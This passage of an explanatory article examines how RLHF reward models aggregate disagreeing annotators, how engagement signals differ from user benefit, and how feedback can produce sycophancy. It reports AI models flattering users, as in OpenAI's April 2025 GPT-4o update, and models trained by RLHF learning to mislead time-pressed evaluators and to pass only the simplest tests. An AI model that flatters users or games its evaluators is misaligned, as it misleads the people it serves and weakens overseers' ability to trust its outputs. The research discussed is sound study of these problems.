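| Both, in equal numbers | 60% | 0.41 |

The pooled data contain 120 choices of A out of 200, so a reward model trained on them gives A a moderately higher reward than B, by 0.41. But annotators strongly favoured A on one question and favoured B on the other, so 0.41 doesn't describe their preference on either. It also differs from the average of the reward differences for the two questions, which is 0.67.

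The result also depends on how many comparisons the developer bought for each question. If three quarters came from the first question, A's share would be 75% and its lead 1.10. If only a quarter did, A's share would be 45% and B would lead by 0.20. B leads whenever the first question supplies fewer than a third of the comparisons, even if no annotator's preferences change.

A developer could avoid this by recording which question each annotator answered and including it in the reward model's input. The model could then give each response two scores, one for each question. Someone would still have to choose which score to use in training the assistant, but they would be making that choice knowingly.

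### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing question an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the annotator's identity and mood, and facts available to the annotator but not to the model.

They illustrate it with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they find out how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by 3.2 units on average. But each comparison counts equally, however much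 the customer gains or loses. Only 20% choose the response that mentions the grant, so its score is 1.39 below the other's, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result. If a developer has unlimited data and samples every pair of responses equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. In their version, this voting rule scores each response by how often people choose it, averaged over the alternatives.

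With a third response, the Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose Response C lists the story's faults rudely. 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C last, while the other 40% want criticism so much that they rank B first, C second and A last. A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. B's average is higher, 70% to A's 60%, so the reward model scores B above A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives B a lead of about 0.31, which predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, although 60% actually choose A.

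If the developer had not collected comparisons with C, A would have ranked first. The scores therefore depend on which other responses the developer showed people.

With ordinary noise, the reward model does rank responses by their average value, provided that hidden context shifts people's valuations of every response independently and in the same random way. An annotator whose mood affects all responses alike might come close to this. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because income greatly affects how people value one response and hardly affects how they value the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

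That doesn't make the Borda count a bad rule, because, as Dai and Fleisig acknowledge, giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous when some people feel strongly about terrible things. They also warn that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences, but think this matters less in RLHF, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring function rather than one winner. Their larger criticism is that RLHF research has focused on predicting judgements of new responses and mostly neglected how to combine judgements when people disagree. They distinguish personal preferences, which a developer could serve by personalising the chatbot, from judgements that affect all users. How a chatbot explains a maths problem may be a matter of personal preference, while how it discusses a conspiracy theory may affect all users.

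### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on the Anthropic comparisons, in which some workers judged helpfulness and others judged harm. They trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, on the harm comparisons, and on both together. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to the response people judged more helpful, and how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one when the request was a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

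| Training comparisons | Accuracy on helpfulness | Harmful response scored higher | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% | 0.53 |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at predicting which response people would find more helpful. It used the same kind of formula and data as a model trained on helpfulness, but the people comparing responses answered a different question. The requests also differed, because workers had tried to provoke bad behaviour when collecting the harmlessness data, so the question may not explain the whole gap.

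The r² column comes from a modified reward model that gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of one. The r² value estimates how much of the variation in scores the text of the responses explains. The remainder is the estimated effect of hidden context, which was much larger in the combined data. A second version of the method gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but showed the same drop for the combined data. The figures are therefore useful for comparing datasets under one method, but a value of 0.53 means little by itself.

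Developers can also use the spread to make training more cautious. When the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its spread, one version of their model gave the harmful response a higher score on 13.4% of the jailbreak requests, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A developer could do this without knowing which question each annotator had answered. But the developer would be choosing the cautious end, and the annotators didn't express a preference for it.

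### What held-out accuracy shows

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these in which it scores the annotator's chosen response higher. InstructGPT's reward models had an accuracy of 72.4% for annotators whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% for annotators left out of training.

These figures are better than they may look. Annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator would have. This disagreement limits how well any single score can predict their choices. Suppose a share m of annotators pick the more popular response in a pair. Two random annotators then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would make m about 84%, and a forecaster who always picked the more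 popular response would be right that often. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the forecaster would be right only 72.6% of the time. The true limit is probably between those figures, assuming that the agreement check and the accuracy test used similar pairs.

But the held-out annotators belonged to the same team and worked from the same instructions, so the 69.6% measures how well the model could predict a new team member's answers to the same kind of question. It doesn't measure how well the model would predict what a user would choose, or what the annotators would have said if the researchers had asked something else.

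In the short-story example, a model that scores A above B agrees with 90% of annotators who say which response they would rather receive, and with 30% of those who say which would help the user more. On the pooled data it agrees with 60%. A model given the question as input would choose A for the first question and B for the second, and would agree with 80%. Half of the disagreement in the pooled data therefore comes from mixing the questions, though someone who saw only the 60% might blame careless annotators.

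Lambert and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal conflicts that arise from combining data from different people or contexts. They put the agreement between people and reward models in early RLHF papers at roughly 60–75%, and recommend testing reward models on examples built to show whether they can tell better text from worse. Such examples would help, provided their creators say what "better" means.

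### What SEAL found in a reward model's scores

Accuracy also doesn't show which features of a response raise its score. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for these features in two versions of a widely downloaded reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on datasets of summaries, web-based answers and instructions. The later one was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparison pairs.

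The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were features the developers wanted the reward model to favor. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features, including eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to a text's score, holding the others constant.

Before training on Anthropic's comparisons, harmlessness lowered a text's score by 0.85 points, and afterwards it raised the score by 2.09. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so the comparisons moved the model in the intended direction on both features. Some of the remaining bonus for eloquence may have come from the older datasets, since the earlier model already had a larger one. Lambert and colleagues say the field presumes, without examining it, that a reward model contains only the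 preferences in its training comparisons, and this result gives some reason to doubt that. But annotators may also find clear, graceful answers more helpful, in which case eloquence isn't a spoiler.

In 26% of pairs, the later model gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected. (This figure covers the whole dataset, although the abstract can be read as limiting it to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people.) In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had matched the human choice and the later one did not. Revel and colleagues call such mismatches "alignment resistance".

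The evidence is unclear on whether the reward model is at fault, as the name suggests. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, so a model that reproduced every worker's choice would also have reproduced many choices the researchers disagreed with, and some mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs. When it did find one, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models had matched that choice, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither had.

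Revel and colleagues take this to mean that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. The annotators may have chosen carelessly and would have sided with the models on a second look, or they may have noticed something that both models missed. The researchers accept that their labels may be unstable, and that judging alignment with a language model's labels risks circularity. Their analysis can locate disagreements, but learning which side was right would require going back to the annotators.

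They also had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred text less positive, the odds of a mismatch rose by about 13%. This small effect favours responses like A, which praises the story, over responses like B.

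### Training people to fit the formula

When people's choices don't fit the assumed formula, a developer can look for a better formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training people or rewording the question so that their answers fit the formula better.

They tested this with simple games on a grid. In the main one, a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of two routes. The formula needs a total for each stretch, which can be calculated in different ways. Partial return adds up the points earned along the way, as Christiano and colleagues did for video clips. Regret measures how far each move fell short of the best one available. A winning lottery ticket has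 a higher partial return than a losing one, but when judged by regret, buying the ticket is a mistake even if it wins.

Showing participants the relevant total for each route, in groups of about 40, moved their choices significantly towards the method used to calculate it. Teaching participants to calculate the total themselves had the same effect in groups of 10, but only the training in partial return still had a significant effect when they moved to a different game.

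Rewording the question had less effect. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group of nine people and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another group of nine. The first wording moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the second had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to move choices towards a third method moved them significantly towards regret instead.

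Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their approach "prescriptive". They say it seeks to change how a person uses their underlying reward function when choosing, not the function itself. This is easy to accept in their games, because the researchers had supplied the reward function and everyone knew that a coin was worth one point. Training participants to add up points taught them to measure a known quantity, and the researchers could check the result by seeing whether the learned scores led the vehicle to play well.

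Those checks sometimes conflicted with the measure of fit. Participants trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the formula better, but reward models built from their answers produced good play less often than those built from untrained participants' answers. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of partial return that makes the rewards hard to identify. In the second game, training participants in regret didn't significantly improve the fit, but the resulting reward models did better. A better fit is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the reward model has learned.

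The short story has no points table to check the choices against. If a developer teaches annotators that "better" means the response that would most improve the next draft, more of them will mark B, and their choices may become more consistent. Those choices wouldn't show whether the annotators had become better at reporting what they already wanted or had simply learned the developer's standard. One way to find out would be to ask them afterwards which response they would rather receive, or to let them choose feedback on their own writing. If the trained answers predicted these later choices better than untrained answers did, the training would have improved the measurement of what annotators wanted. Otherwise, it would have shaped their answers to fit the developer's standard.

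Shaping annotators' answers can be reasonable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that developers might want people to follow a particular formula, even if another described their choices more accurately, because it makes learning easier or more efficient. A developer who wants the assistant to follow a standard may also want annotators to learn it, though the scores then measure conformity to that standard, as with any prescriptive annotation. The researchers cite work suggesting that human judgements in RLHF are more like survey measurements than observations of stable preferences, and that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system. Their method applies mainly to decisions made over several steps, whereas most chatbot training scores single responses, for which the different ways of adding up rewards give largely the same result.

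### Claims a developer can defend

The table pairs claims that a developer could defend with versions that go too far.

| Evidence | Defensible claim | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 0.99 above B | The model predicts that about 73% of annotators answering this question would choose A | People want A much more than B |
| 69.6% accuracy on left-out annotators | The model can often predict how similar annotators will answer under the same instructions | The model has learned human preferences |
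| One score from pooled questions or people | The score reflects how often responses won in this particular mixture of comparisons | The score shows which response benefits users most on average |
| Harmlessness adds 2.09 points | The model scores text higher when GPT-4 Turbo labels it harmless, other labelled features being equal | The model shares people's idea of harm |
| Trained annotators fit the formula better | Training made their answers more like the ones the formula assumes | Training revealed what they really wanted |

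An overstated claim may still be true. Perhaps most users do want what the annotators chose, and are better off for getting it. But a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons to show this, such as what users do when they choose for themselves.

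## Training on what users do

An annotator who compares two opinions of a short story is judging feedback on someone else's work. A developer can also record what the person who asked for the opinion does next. They may click a thumbs-up, ask for another answer, rewrite the text, keep talking or come back the next day. Some developers train on these records, usually alongside other signals.

Behavioral signals are closer to revealed preferences when they come from real users who have a use for the answer, and when their choices involve giving something up.

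| Signal | Who gives it | What it costs them | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's comparison | A paid worker | Nothing beyond the work | A stated preference at most |
| Thumbs up or down | A user | One click | A stated preference about the user's own request |
| Follow-up message | A user | Some typing | Partly a statement about the last answer, partly an attempt to get a better one |
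| Regenerated answer | A user | A short wait | A weak revealed preference for trying again over keeping this answer |
| Edited answer | A user | The work of rewriting | A revealed preference for the new wording over the old |
| Continued conversation | A user | Time | A revealed preference for staying over leaving at that moment |
| Return visit | A user | Time, and a fresh decision to come | A revealed preference for the chatbot over whatever else the user might do |

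A thumbs-up comes from the person using the chatbot, but that person has nothing at stake in the click. Users may also approve of nearly everything. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied Chai, an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They found that 84.3% of rated messages got the top rating of four stars and only 1.6% got one star. They trained reward models on these ratings and used them to pick the chatbot's replies. On Chai, at least, most of the useful information was in the low ratings. A model that predicted four-star ratings made conversations 1.2% longer, which was within the margin of error. A model that predicted two stars or more, and so separated one-star messages from the rest, made them 8.7% longer.

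Regenerating an answer shows some dissatisfaction with it, though on an entertainment app it may also show curiosity. An edit is more informative because the user writes the alternative, which a developer can treat as preferred to the original. But the user may have left some sentences unchanged because they liked them or because they couldn't be bothered to fix them.

Continued conversation and return visits cost more, though neither is a choice between A and B.

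### What users say in their next message

Many users comment on an answer while asking for the next one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled such comments in 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat gave people free use of a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS mostly drew people who wanted to try out and compare models. The labels covered praise, rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for missing information. More than half of users' messages at later turns contained such feedback, and praise was rare.

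Praise turned out to be a doubtful thing to reward. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests, and in LMSYS many of these users were trying to jailbreak it. The praise was presumably sincere. These users got what they wanted, and a developer who trained on their approval would be teaching the model to give it to them. (In WildChat the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so praise there may often have followed a good answer to a hard question.)

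Complaints give more information about what the user wanted. For requests whose original answers drew complaints, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request and the complaint. A reward model that saw only the request scored the second answer higher in 19% of the LMSYS comparisons. When it also saw the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since an answer to a complaint can look odd to a judge who hasn't read the complaint. But the gap also shows that a guess based on the request alone can be far from what the user goes on to ask for, and annotators usually have to make that guess.

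Training models on the content of users' complaints helped on a test of short questions written by researchers, but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. Feedback is also hard to find at scale. Liu and colleagues prompted a language model to label whole conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because moving on often means the answer worked, but people also move on when they have given up on a point. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model classifies the user's next message as positive or negative feedback on the last answer. The model is instructed to count users who "simply move on to the next stage" as giving positive feedback, but to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral.

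### Different behaviour, different chatbots

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several signals on the same dataset, which contained 3.1 million messages from users of the social chatbot BlenderBot and as many from the chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. They generated 20 candidate replies at a time and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and a language model labelled replies that were controversial or unfriendly.

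| Signal the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary chatbot (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

All these signals come from real users who spent some effort, yet they lead to rather different chatbots. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may have provoked users into answering again. A classifier that counts words can't distinguish a long, angry answer from an enthusiastic one. Crowdworkers still preferred the replies chosen to elicit long answers by the widest margin, so their judgements did not reveal the extra unfriendliness either.

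Irvine and colleagues found a similar split between short-term and long-term engagement. They gave separate groups of new Chai users chatbots that used different reward models to pick replies, and followed the users for thirty days. When the reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, conversations were 23.6% longer than with no reward model, and 12.1% more users were still active on day 30. When it predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of regenerating it, conversations were only 3.6% longer, but 24.7% more users were still active. Combining the two made conversations 16.8% longer and left 30.3% more users active on day 30.

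Behaviour also responds to things unrelated to the answer. Adding one second of delay shortened Chai conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer, which is reasonable for an entertainment app. The assumption fits the user with the short story less well, since that user might stop chatting and return to the manuscript after a good answer.

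### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. It had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they would like to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

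OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

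Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were used as a proxy for whether an answer had served the user. This is often reasonable, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up for Response A would accurately record that the user was pleased. But the user never saw Response B, so we can't tell from the click whether the praise in Response A was more useful than Response B.

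OpenAI also relied on users' reactions when it decided whether to release the update. In a small A/B test, it gave some users the new model and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The results looked good. But if people tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, they will do so in a test as well as in the training data, so the test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and now calls that the wrong decision.

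The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The company restored the earlier model and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, without saying how. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came for. It also tracks how regularly they come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

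These are OpenAI's explanations of its own mistake. It calls them an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes. They are therefore better evidence that users' approval differed from the company's idea of a good answer than of how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI describes a move from stated preferences, given in a moment, towards revealed preferences, which take weeks to observe.

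### Paid choices and written descriptions

When people have something at stake, their choices can be a better guide to what they want than their words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked whether an AI agent learns more about how a person wants it to act from the person's choices or from their written instructions. Participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

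Ellis and Huang excluded six of the 296 people who finished because they had written uninformative instructions and 23 because they had pasted text in, which left 267. For each person, they set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's first 13 choices and the other received the person's written instructions.

The agents that had seen choices predicted 74% of the later choices, those with instructions predicted 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%. The difference between the first two is less than half a question per person on a set of 13 lottery pairs, but it was statistically reliable, and a repeat with the model GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions if they were on difficult pairs or on pairs designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices,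 such as those where one lottery was plainly better, were not enough.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description from each person's 13 choices, an agent given that description predicted 73%, about as well as an agent given the choices themselves. People's own descriptions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546.

Results also varied between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate.

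Ellis and Huang call the choices revealed preferences and the instructions stated preferences, but these labels need some care when applying the result to RLHF. The instructions are not stated preferences in the strict sense of answers on which nothing depends, because the agent that followed them might determine the writer's bonus. The first 13 choices never paid out directly, but they mattered because an agent that had seen them would choose lotteries for the same person.

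An RLHF comparison looks much like this, except that annotators don't bear the consequences of what the model learns from their picks. It has the form of what Ellis and Huang call revealed preference but lacks the stakes, so their 74% figure is not evidence that annotators' comparisons reveal preferences in the economist's sense.

The experiment offers some support for the comparison format. Both agents worked from information that affected the participant's pay, so the gap between them reflects the difference between making choices and describing preferences. That is a reason to think developers learn more from comparisons than from asking annotators to write down what they like. To measure the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to add a group who made the same 13 choices with no money involved.

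The score also rewards an agent for predicting whatever the person does, including mistakes. Some participants often broke the consistency rules of expected utility theory, for example by changing their choice when the researchers scaled down the chances of winning in both lotteries by the same factor. The choice-based agents' advantage was about six points larger among people who did this at every opportunity than among people who never did. If those people would correct their choices on reflection, an agent trained on the choices would copy errors they would want it to avoid.

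### Where engagement and stated preferences part ways

Online platforms have much more experience than chatbot developers of optimising for user behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply to a post, repost it or spend two minutes on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes this as optimising revealed preferences, since the ranking treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

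The researchers tested the idea on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So for political tweets, at least, users spent time on a selection they said they would rather not have.

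The disagreement is smaller than critics of engagement might expect and is concentrated in one kind of content. Most participants were fairly young, a larger share were Democrats than among Twitter users overall, and each rated only about twenty tweets at one point in time.

Stated preferences also don't settle what a platform should show. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Someone who wanted to be well informed about politics might not want this timeline either.

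### Why session length can't show what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a theory of why this happens even when a platform wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform, which can see only behaviour, to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

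In their model each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences count as the user's real ones. Someone scrolls through a series of items. After each item there is a probability p that it appeals to the impulsive self, which then takes the next item without thinking. The authors call p "moreishness". If it doesn't appeal, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. That self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a session and its expected benefit are

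length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

The second term in each formula covers items the user consumes after they stop wanting any. The table applies the formulas to invented values, with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
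| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Holds interest for longer, but each item is worth less | 0 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 8 | 2 |

All three changes lengthen the session from 5 items to 8, so a platform that measures only length would count them as equal improvements, even though one raises the benefit and two cut it by more than half. If the platform kept raising p from the starting point, the benefit would fall to zero when sessions reached 10 items. Beyond that, the thoughtful self would stop visiting and engagement would collapse.

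Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content strongly makes people want to keep going and all of it is worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to check whether these conditions hold. It can survey a small share of users and see whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction. It can also count how many people open the app, because in the model the thoughtful self makes that decision. And it can insert breaks and see who leaves, since people who leave at the first break were probably staying out of impulse. ChatGPT began showing break reminders in long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI presents them as a way to help users control their time, but users' responses to them would also be evidence of this kind.

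### From feeds to chat assistants

The argument about session length applies to chat assistants with little change. An assistant that spread its advice on the short story over eight messages would record a longer session than one that gave it all at once. The user would spend the extra time thoughtfully collecting advice in small pieces, as in the last row of the table, so the argument doesn't depend on an impulsive self. OpenAI has made the same point, remarking that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

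The part about impulse applies less directly to chatbots, because a feed supplies the next item automatically, while a chatbot waits for the user to type, which gives the thoughtful self a chance to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar assumption in an extension of their model, in which having to choose the next item interrupts the pull of the last one. So p may be low for someone who wants a recipe or a corrected paragraph. It may be higher on companion apps, or when the chatbot ends every reply with a question. Pang and colleagues found that most of their signals led to more replies that asked the user for information. A signal that favoured non-negative messages of at least five words raised the share of such replies from 32.5% to 60%.

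A more serious difficulty is that the theory assumes the thoughtful self can judge accurately what a visit is worth. The user who believes Response A's praise can't. They come back the next day with another story because they have thought about it and concluded that the chatbot gives good advice, which is a factual mistake rather than an impulse. In the model they would look like a satisfied customer, with a low p and a high v.

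Return visits are a sensible check on compulsive use, but they can't reveal this mistake, and rewarding them might make it more common. The reward models on Chai raised the share of users who came back by as much as 30%, but nobody measured whether those users were better off. Gabriel lists ignorance first among the reasons people choose things that harm them, and recording more of their choices doesn't make them better informed. The user might judge Response A differently after the magazine replied, but by then the thumbs-up is already in the training data.

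## Collecting better-informed preferences

Developers can try to bring judgements closer to people's ideal preferences by changing the conditions in which annotators judge. Annotators can take longer, get help finding faults, learn more about the model they are training, or wait until they know how the model's advice turned out. These changes cost money, so it matters how much quick judgements differ from informed ones. The difference is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, where researchers can tell when annotators chose a response they would probably have rejected with better information.

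### Agreeable answers and correct ones

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The assistants often commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Our user with the short story would have been in this position.

To see whether human feedback had contributed, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen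 by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, and workers also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 common misconceptions. For each one they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

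The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for flattery, because a correction without an explanation is also less helpful. The 45% figure is better evidence, but it is close to a worst case, since the researchers used another reward model to help pick each agreeable response from 4,096 samples. Vanity can't explain the crowdworkers' mistakes, because they did not hold the misconceptions. They were choosing between two convincing texts on subjects they didn't know, and the researchers had not let them look anything up. More information would probably have changed many of their choices.

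### When agreement is right

Later work suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than earlier work implied, and more often justified. For example, a good response agrees with a user who says that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to label users' claims with categories such as valid, invalid or contested, and to rate how far each response agreed with the user. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

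The researchers applied this to Anthropic's comparisons and to two other datasets. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment is meant to capture a range of values and has annotators from five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

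| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, workers favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user's moral claim was invalid. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is less reassuring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may choose the response they personally like, while the Community Alignment format may lead people to judge with values in mind. If so, letting users judge responses to their own requests has a drawback, because someone who has just described a quarrel may be less likely than others to notice that they were in the wrong.

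A small gap in the data can still have a larger effect on a model. The researchers point out that rewarding agreement with correct claims may teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. They also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the request raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Better comparisons alone may not remove this effect, which comes from outside training.

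### Three minutes with a long passage

Time pressure produces a larger gap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge whether answers from models before and after RLHF were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read properly. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

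People working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers about the passages and the full set of tests for the programs, so the experiment comes close to comparing hurried judgements with informed ones.

| Task | What training rewarded | Change in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | A model of people's judgements on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
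| Passages | A model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

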